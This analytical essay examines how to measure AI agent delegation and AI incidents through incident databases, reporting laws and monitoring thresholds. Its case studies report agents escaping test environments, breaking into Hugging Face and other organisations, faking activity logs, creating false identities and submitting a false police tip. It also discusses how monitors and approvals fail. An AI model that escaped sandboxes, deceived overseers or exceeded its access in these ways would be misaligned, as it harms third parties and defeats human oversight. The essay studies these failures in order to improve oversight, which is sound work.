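After mid-January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that people may also have moved from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The decline therefore doesn't show that established users became more cautious.

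New users can lower the figure even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose new users account for half of all turns and none of the very long ones. The longest 1 in 1,000 of all turns are then the longest 2 in 1,000 of established users' turns, so the cut-off is lower than it would be for established users alone.

Averages can mislead in the same way. If new and experienced users both approve actions automatically more often than before, the overall rate can still fall because new users, who do so less often, make up a larger share of all users.

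| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approved sessions, new users | 20% | 22% |
| Auto-approved sessions, experienced users | 40% | 44% |
| New users' share of all sessions | 50% | 80% |
| Auto-approved sessions, everyone | 30% | 26.4% |

Publishing separate figures for users with different levels of experience, as Anthropic did for auto-approval, avoids this problem. Forecasters of mesothelioma deaths grouped men by when they were born for a similar reason.

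A change in the software is harder to correct for. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans started in "auto mode" unless someone had chosen another default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, instead of asking the user for approval. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. A count of actions that people approved would have dropped sharply after each change, even though users' trust in Claude had not suddenly increased.

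A drop like that wouldn't necessarily make agents more dangerous, because the approvals it removed had provided little protection. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

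Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be less careful in a test environment than with their own code. But the difference is so large that "approved by a human" can't be good evidence that someone checked the action. The label "not approved by a human" is just as ambiguous, because a record with only two categories would group sessions that skip permission requests with sessions in which an automated check reviewed every action. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips these requests.

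### Delegation inside AI companies

None of the public counts covers the work that AI companies delegate to their own models. The AI Agent Index excludes internal systems, and private tools don't appear in public repositories. If companies delegate part of building a model, a mistake there could affect many products, because nearly all the agents in the index run on a few families of models.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated it. The figure would more than triple if it included all the research on which AI collaborated, which was more than 90% according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The rise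 since February is more informative than either level, provided that the rating method stayed the same.

Outsiders can't yet check such estimates fully. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams.

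OpenAI publishes a wider set of measures, which *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) sorts into inputs (such as how much OpenAI staff use agents), process, and outputs (such as lines of code changed and experiments run). All are input indicators in the sense used here, because even the "outputs" measure research activity, not harm.

Counts of AI deployments and delegated actions also give little information about who makes the important decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September people still set research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. A company makes few such decisions, so handing them to an AI system would barely change the number of delegated actions.

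### What to record about each action

A log would be much more useful if it recorded what permission the agent had for each action, whether anyone could reverse the action, what was at stake and what review the action received. The software that runs an agent already has some of this information when the action happens, and people often can't reconstruct it later.

The entry for permission should include the original request, what the agent was allowed to do, and who or what authorised it. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, which auto mode blocked. A log of the attempted action alone wouldn't have shown that it went far beyond the request.

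Whether an action can be reversed depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action. A command that discards changes to code destroys work only if the programmer hasn't saved the changes elsewhere. Auto mode therefore checks for unsaved changes before it allows such a command, and the agent's software could store the result in the log.

Stakes are harder to assess. Stein estimated them from a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people, but each rating covers a whole occupation, and a tool for doctors may only process images, with no power to prescribe drugs. Better measures would be the amount of money involved, the number of people affected and where any data is sent. The destination matters because code that is routinely uploaded to a company's private repository can expose the company's secrets if it is uploaded to a public one.

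For human review, the log should record what the person saw, when they saw it and whether they changed anything. People seem to examine plans more carefully than single actions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. A company could also include an occasional harmless test among its employees' approval requests, as in Anthropic's experiment, to estimate how often employees would catch a dangerous command.

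These invented entries show how the four records work together.

| Action | Permission | Reversible? | Stakes | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a file in a test copy | Standing rule | Yes | Very low | None |
| Sends a price quote | Automated check | No | One customer, $2,000 | Employee edited the plan beforehand |
| Rewrites customer records | User's instruction | For seven days, from a backup | 40,000 customers | Employee approved the command after 60 earlier requests |

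A count of actions that a person approved one by one would include only the last entry. That entry probably most needs another look, because the employee had already answered 60 requests and the backup will soon expire.

With such records, a monitor could count the dangerous combinations separately. Suppose an agent service's monthly actions rise from 1 million to 1.5 million, while those that are irreversible, high-stakes and unreviewed rise from 500 to 2,000. The total has grown by half, but the actions most likely to cause serious harm have quadrupled. They still make up only 0.13% of all actions, so an average risk score would hardly change.

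Each entry would also need a label linking it to the other actions in the same task, so that reviewers could find harmful sequences of steps that look harmless individually. Developers should publish the dates when they change default settings. They would also have to agree on definitions before anyone could add up figures from different companies, because one company might count every email its agents send as "irreversible" while another counts only payments.

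## How much warning do counts of AI incidents give?

Counts of AI incidents give little advance warning, because most of the events counted have already done harm, and months can pass before anyone notices or publishes them. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under broader definitions, nearly did, so the count is mainly an outcome indicator. The count also rises when journalists and editors search harder, so it is hard to tell whether harm is growing. Individual incidents have been more useful than the totals, because several in 2026 exposed failures that no count of deployments or delegated actions would have shown.

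### Two databases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough for the event to qualify. Their review makes the records fairly reliable, but it is slow, and the collection leans towards English-language media and events that attracted a lot of attention.

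The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a broader monitor, which automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026, its highest monthly figure so far, and its six-month average was 326. At that average rate, it would record about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database had for 2025.

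Both series have risen steeply, but both depend heavily on news coverage, so they would also rise if journalists simply wrote more about AI. In a survey that Stanford HAI conducted with McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, although a larger share of those with incidents had three to five in 2025. The rise in the databases could still be real, because many of the victims are individuals and organisations can report only the incidents they notice.

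The totals also combine very different harms. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, sorted the 148 incidents it added between May and July 2026 into broad themes. His *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 27 scams and impersonations and 25 cases of political influence, but only 11 incidents in the group that covers AI agents and cybersecurity. The total could double because of fake celebrity advertisements even if agents did no more harm than before.

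Someone interested in delegation would therefore follow the group of 11 incidents, but that is too few to show a trend quickly. If the true average were 11 a quarter and incidents happened independently, chance alone would usually produce quarterly counts from 5 to 18.

### Why a count is not a frequency

Editors added the 148 incidents in three months, but the incidents did not necessarily happen in those months. The table sorts the first 122 incidents on Atherton's list by their event dates in the database.

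| Date of the incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 10 |
| 2025 | 37 |
| January–April 2026 | 31 |
| May–July 2026 | 41 |
| No date | 3 |

Only a third of the incidents happened during the three months. One of the older cases, a wrongful arrest in Maryland after a facial recognition search, took place in June 2021. The 37 incidents from 2025 raise that year's total, and Stanford HAI warns that the totals for past years keep changing.

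Late entries can make a rising hazard look as if it is falling. Suppose the number of incidents grows by 25% each quarter, and editors record half of them in the quarter when they happen, 30% in the next and the rest in the one after.

| Quarter | Incidents that happened | Share recorded so far | Incidents recorded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two quarters ago | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Last quarter | 125 | 80% | 100 |
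| This quarter | 156 | 50% | 78 |

The recorded figures stay level and then drop by 22%, although incidents have risen by more than half. A monitor could avoid this error by counting each quarter's recorded incidents at the same point, such as the last day of the quarter. Those counts would have been 50, 62 and 78, which shows the growth correctly. The comparison works only if editors keep searching in the same way.

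Counts of AI incidents depend partly on where people look. Reports about AI-generated media in Kosovo's election led Atherton to look more closely at local coverage and then search for older cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 in the political group. Atherton cautions that such clusters don't measure how often harm happened in a country. The search was still worthwhile because it preserved cases that the international press had largely missed. Similar searches elsewhere would probably find more.

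The date and number of incidents can depend on who records them. The AI Incident Database's *Claude* page dates a break-in by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 to 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed it. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers break-ins at three organisations in a single entry and dates them between April and July.

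The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced a similar choice of what to count in July 2026. It ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, most of them part of one agent's sustained effort. AISI treated them all as one security incident, but a database could reasonably record 1, 10 or 19 incidents.

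### What the definitions include

A narrow legal definition of an incident produces a low count even when companies report everything the law requires. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions, which the table summarises. New York's deadline in the table comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Definition | What counts | Near misses | Reporting deadline |
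|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework: "AI incident" | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of rights | No | None |
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | No | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
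| California's SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Four kinds of event, three of which require harm | Only some cases of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act: "critical safety incident" | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours |

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Under that law, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, counts only once it has caused harm.

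The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts even if it causes no harm, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York originally planned its own definition, based on 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but adopted California's instead. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois uses the same definition in a law that also takes effect at the start of 2027.

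Public databases can cover more kinds of events because they impose no duties on anyone. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged "near harm event", and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes events that could have done harm but didn't. Process industries have long recorded near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely used equivalent for AI.

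Outsiders may also learn little from the reports the law does require. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents but exempts reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and must send its own to the Legislature and the Governor. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

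### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out of a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for information that would help them do well in the test. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. Around 700 agents took part, according to METR's later investigation.

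This was a serious failure, and a count of deployments would have missed it because one of the models was unreleased. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, a California official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the failure "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, although lawmakers might expect an incident reporting law to cover such an event.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the law might not apply. The break-in caused limited financial damage and no physical injury, so only the rule on deception could cover it. When they wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. It was also unclear whether an attack on one technology company showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe.

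METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that they were deceptive. The condition about catastrophic risk is still a problem, because the law requires a company to report an incident only if it showed a higher risk, and a regulator would often need a detailed report to decide whether it did. Arnold and Llerena call this a chicken-and-egg problem, and the Hugging Face case supports their point.

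OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The brief says EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with other companies.

OpenAI let two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their report therefore couldn't establish what OpenAI knew before the break-in.

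OpenAI's agents had been acting outside their limits for months before they attacked Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In early September, Reuters connected the company to another incident, in May, in which agents had taken over a German website. A count of incidents made in June would have included neither, because the information came out later.

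### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic disclosed similar events on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. In three cases, Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. The instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet.

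The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious. Anthropic has also given METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

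In October Anthropic described a set of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It reported that Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on its web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

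Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia through a form on the police department's website. It had been making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. In the tip, it claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description. Police systems marked the tip as spam, so homicide investigators never received it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

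### From act to publication

An incident can go through up to three delays before it enters the public count. The harm lag runs from the act to the harm, the detection delay from the harm until someone notices it, and the publication delay from then until the public can find out. Each delay has a different remedy, so a monitor should record them separately.

The harm lag is often close to zero. A parent who believes a cloned voice may send money during the call. The lag can be much longer when an agent leaves behind something that can cause harm later, such as code. In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the harm might have come weeks later, when other people used it.

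The next table lists cases with reasonably clear dates. Each detection delay starts from the act rather than from any resulting harm, because AISI found none in its own case and the police tip never reached investigators.

| Incident in 2026 | Act | Detection | Publication | Detection delay | Publication delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | Up to 3 days | 7 days |
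| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 72 days | 11 days |
| Claude's fourth break-in | January | August | 9 September | About 7 months | 1–6 weeks |

In the two Anthropic cases, most of the time passed before anyone at the company noticed. AISI was much faster because its security team saw unusual data leaving one of its systems, and it stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. Even so, AISI acknowledged that general security monitoring caught the activity only after it happened, and that monitoring designed for the test could have caught it sooner or blocked it.

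Legal reporting deadlines shorten only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, nine days after it found the tip. That would have met a 15-day deadline, but the police still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. To shorten that delay, a rule would have had to require companies to check their logs more often.

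Agents' activity may also grow a lot during these delays. If it doubled every 6 months, it would grow by 37% in the 83 days between the false tip and Anthropic's report, and by about 150% between the January break-in and its publication in September. Readers of such a report would be learning how agents behaved when far fewer of them were at work.

### What single incidents can reveal

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to count, much as ozone measurements revealed losses that the forecasts had left out. The instructions for the Philadelphia task told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms, and Claude submitted a tip through one. In a log of delegated actions, the tip might have looked like any other completed form. The gap in the instructions became obvious only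 because of what Claude wrote in the tip.

In AISI's incident, one agent created false identities to persuade a real person to accept its code. Agents in separate runs also used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left on a public website. AISI said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It has since begun to restrict internet access more tightly, introduce real-time monitoring and check past tests for similar behaviour.

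AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. The incident shows that agents can behave this way, but because the test conditions differed from ordinary use, it can't be used to estimate how often they do so there. Incident reports are generally better for discovering a kind of failure than for measuring how common it is.

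Single, well-documented incidents can also change what companies and governments are willing to do. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the state sued OpenAI in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). That one event prompted all of these actions, while the rise from 233 to 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database had no comparable effect.

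But other organisations had very little time to respond to the same break-in. AISI's agents began their unauthorised actions on 25 July, four days after OpenAI said what had happened, which would have been a short time to redesign the test. AISI says it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

An earlier report might have helped AISI. If OpenAI had been required to report the irregular activity of May within 15 days, and officials had immediately passed on a warning, AISI would have had at least 40 days' notice before its own incident. This assumes the activity looked serious enough to report at the time, which people outside OpenAI can't yet judge.

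### Near misses and internal use

GovAI's brief recommends requiring reports of this kind by extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Both changes are needed. A near-miss rule limited to released products would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased model, and a rule on internal use that applied only to serious harm would not have covered the false police tip.

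The other recommendations would make each report more useful. Governments would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and would specify which data developers must keep. More reliable ways of identifying agents would help the victim of an attack find out whose agent was responsible, which Hugging Face initially could not do. Developers would have to plan repairs, show that they had carried them out and share the lessons. GovAI also suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.

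Near misses would give regulators more events to learn from, some of them before serious harm occurs. Even in process safety, however, it is uncertain whether a rise in near misses predicts a disaster, and for AI there is no record of catastrophes to test the link against.

Reports of near misses are therefore most useful when they lead to an easy, specific fix. AISI doesn't need to know the probability of a catastrophe to decide that a test agent shouldn't have unrestricted internet access. A government considering a burdensome restriction on all agents would need better evidence than a rise in the number of reports.

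### Burden, silence and uneven detection

A broad definition can produce more reports than anyone can review. Anthropic's widest search flagged 9.2 million transcripts to find four serious incidents. Most flagged transcripts were not near misses, but someone still had to build a system to sort them. Sidhu and colleagues say that checking large numbers of alerts is already a lot of work.

US state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so Arnold and Llerena think governments could require reports on more kinds of event without imposing a heavy burden. They suggest a brief notice while a company is dealing with the problem and a fuller report afterwards. Companies could combine less urgent events in periodic reports. This seems better than a single deadline, provided that events that endanger other organisations still trigger an immediate warning.

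Incentives to stay silent are harder to remove. A company that volunteers information invites more scrutiny than one that says nothing, and Arnold and Llerena warn that badly designed rules can strengthen the incentive to stay silent. If a company only has to report what its risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for them, the easiest way to avoid reporting is to assess less carefully.

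Published incident counts can rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and finds 60 of them, while another has 300 and finds 30. The first appears twice as dangerous, although the second has three times as many incidents. A regulator that penalised companies for high counts would encourage the first to search less. Safe harbours and anonymised reports would weaken that incentive, but overly broad protection could also shelter careless companies.

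Victims don't reliably notice incidents. According to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure hadn't noticed that Claude had entered their systems. Automated monitors miss incidents too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Neither victims nor monitors are likely to notice harm spread thinly over many people.

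A count of AI incidents is hard to interpret without a description of the search that produced it. Anthropic's first search found 3 break-ins in 141,000 transcripts, or 21 per million. The wider search found 4 in 481 million, or 0.008 per million. The rates differ by a factor of about 2,500 because the first search concentrated on the tests most likely to contain a break-in. Any figure for incidents per action therefore also depends on which actions the search covered.

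## How could AI counts be combined into a warning that triggers action?

AI counts could trigger action if a monitor tracked reach, exposure and failures separately, and set a threshold and a response for each in advance. An incident total can rise because agents have become more dangerous or because people use them more. The number of actions delegated to agents doesn't show how often those actions go wrong. Dividing incidents by actions gives a useful failure rate, but that rate can fall while harm grows if the number of actions rises fast enough.

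### Totals and rates

The yearly total in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Suppose delegated actions rose tenfold over the same period. The action figures in this table are invented, because nobody counts all delegated actions.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 233 | 362 | +55% | How much harm did people record? |
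| Delegated actions | 100 million | 1 billion | +900% | How many chances were there for something to go wrong? |
| Incidents per million actions | 2.33 | 0.36 | −84% | How often did an action go wrong? |

A developer needs the incident rate to tell whether a repair worked, but a police force deciding how many investigators to hire needs the total number of incidents. The total grew even though the rate fell, because there were ten times as many actions. The rate would have had to fall by 90% to keep the total level.

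A rate is misleading if its numerator and denominator cover different things. Many incidents in the database are scams that involved no agent, so dividing them by the number of agents' actions makes little sense. Trivial actions can also lower the rate. If an agent that pays refunds starts making nine read-only checks before each payment, its actions rise tenfold and its incidents per action fall by 90%, even if just as many payments go wrong. A better denominator is the number of consequential actions, such as payments.

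Public records of agent failures don't include the number of agents running, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events and vulnerabilities but gives no failure rates for this reason.

Dividing a count by the amount of activity can change how companies compare. Companies testing self-driving cars in California report both the miles driven and the disengagements, which are the times a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements by four companies and found that the companies ranked differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile. They suggest tool calls or hours of work as the equivalent of miles for AI agents.

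### What does zero incidents prove?

A record with no incidents puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit can be high when agents take many actions. If each action independently has a probability p of causing an incident, the probability of none in n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

p ≈ 3 / n

A million actions without an incident show, with 95% confidence, that the incident rate is below about 3 per million. At 50 million actions a day, there could still be up to about 150 incidents a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the record can't confirm it.

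The calculation also assumes that monitors detect every incident. If they detect only a fraction d, the limit becomes 3 / (n × d). If they detect one in ten, a million actions without a recorded incident are consistent with a rate of up to 30 per million, or 1,500 incidents a day.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of its internal agents' coding sessions over five months and that none had triggered the highest level of alert, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 had triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. If there were 30 million sessions, the formula would put the rate of the most serious behaviour below one in 10 million.

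Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A count of zero covers only monitored activity, and monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped, so the earlier zero was no evidence about those agents. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

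IT Brief UK also reports that OpenAI's monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This is a useful check on detection, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 30 cases, the monitor could still be missing up to 10% of such cases. It might miss a larger share of the cases that employees didn't notice.

### Many agents, one model

The 3/n rule fails when actions aren't independent. Suppose a million actions come from 2,000 tasks of 500 actions each, and an agent that misunderstands its task gets most of the steps wrong. The record then contains 2,000 independent trials, not a million, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15% of tasks. At 50 million actions a day, or 100,000 tasks, this limit allows up to 150 failed tasks a day, each with up to 500 harmful actions.

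Agents running the same model are even less independent, because they share its flaws. A million actions may include none in which an agent read a particular malicious web page, but if that page later becomes popular, thousands of agents could fail at about the same time. A new model version also changes the flaws, so an absence of failures in the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

Using one agent to check another may add little protection if both run the same model and tend to miss the same dangerous actions. Two agents that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would both miss only 1% if their failures were independent, but could both miss nearly 10% if they missed mostly the same ones. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents with the same model often failed together, and they advise against multiplying failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

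Clustered failures also make trends harder to detect. In the self-driving data, Waymo's monthly disengagement counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish an apparent decline of about 2% a month in Waymo's disengagements per mile from chance.

### A worked monitoring table

Suppose an authority monitors agents that pay invoices and edit customer records. It calls an action consequential if nobody can reverse it, or if it involves more than $1,000 or more than 100 customers. It calls an incident severe if it costs more than $1 million or if an agent enters another organisation's systems. The figures are illustrative.

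| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Threshold | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using the agents | 900 | 1,250 | 1,000 | Users must keep standard logs and practise working without the agents |
| Consequential actions | 3.0 million | 4.3 million | 4.2 million | Hire and train more investigators |
| Near misses per million consequential actions | 50 | 40 | Above 80 or below 20 | Above 80, repair the most common cause; below 20, test whether people are reporting |
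| Incidents per million consequential actions | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 | Halve the amount agents can move without an independent check |
| Severe incidents | 0 | 0 | 1 | Suspend that type of action wherever the same model performs it |

The number of organisations measures reach, or how many would be affected if a widely used model failed. The number of consequential actions measures exposure, and the next two rows measure how often that exposure leads to failure. The last row uses a count instead of a rate because one severe incident is reason enough to act.

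The threshold for consequential actions depends on how long the authority takes to add investigators. It can investigate 24 incidents a quarter, which corresponds to 12 million actions a quarter at 2 incidents per million actions. Quarterly actions double every 6 months, and new investigators take 9 months to hire and train. In that time actions grow by a factor of 2^(9/6), or 2.8, so the authority has to start hiring when they reach about 12 / 2.8 = 4.2 million a quarter.

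The incident threshold has to allow for chance. At a true rate of 2 per million, the authority should expect about 9 incidents this quarter. The threshold of 4 per million corresponds to more than 17 incidents. If incidents were independent, chance alone would produce that many in fewer than 1 in 100 quarters. Clustered incidents would produce more false alarms.

The near-miss row has a lower limit as well as an upper one because a very low figure may mean people have stopped reporting. The authority can check for this by planting harmless faults and counting how many are reported.

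This quarter, reach and exposure have crossed their thresholds. The responses require fairly few resources and don't stop anyone from using agents. The incident rate has fallen from 2.0 per million actions (6 incidents in 3.0 million) to about 1.6 (7 in 4.3 million). That difference could easily be chance, so it isn't a reason to relax the rules.

Agreeing on responses in advance prevents a long argument after an alarm, when stopping has become harder. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule of this kind that the company adopted after the Hugging Face break-in. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue.

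### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

Most developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Few of the thresholds in these frameworks are measurable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

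Their ideal framework resembles the monitoring table. It pairs a measure of risk with a measure of protection, and if the risk measure crosses its threshold, the protection measure has to reach its own. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical risk thresholds. None scored above 10% on numerical standards for the safeguards on released models, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. No company stated the risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity.

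OpenAI and xAI were partial exceptions. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement included progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. xAI gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. The scores reflect companies' written commitments, so their practice could be better or worse. Ten of the 12 also scored 10% or less on tracking risks outside the model, such as what attackers can do, so companies following these frameworks are unlikely to notice a rise in delegation.

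Newer assessments found the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds as still largely qualitative or based on capabilities, without the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' cybersecurity thresholds. Google DeepMind's depended on how much expected harm a model would add and OpenAI's on what a model can do, while Anthropic's February 2026 framework had no cybersecurity threshold. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

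Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common unit for misuse:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $50,000 in damage from each success, the expected harm is $1 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm rises to $3 million. Counts of activity would help to estimate the number of attempts. The chance of success and the damage are harder to estimate, and Anterola and colleagues describe their values for cyberattacks as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number.

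An imprecise threshold can still trigger action. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but doesn't define "many". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

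By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)), and released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. The threshold led to costly steps within days, but OpenAI chose the test, judged the result and decided when the safeguards were good enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was already rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

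### Society's capacity to cope

The same number of delegated actions is more dangerous where people can't detect failures or manage without the agents. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) proposes indicators for these conditions. It takes a framework designed for countries, adapts it to companies that deploy agents, and applies it to Microsoft's public documents.

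The framework covers vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. A company increases vulnerability when its agents reach more users, especially in critical infrastructure. It increases coping capacity by giving customers monitoring tools and help during an incident, and adaptive capacity by restricting dangerous uses or sharing what it learns from failures.

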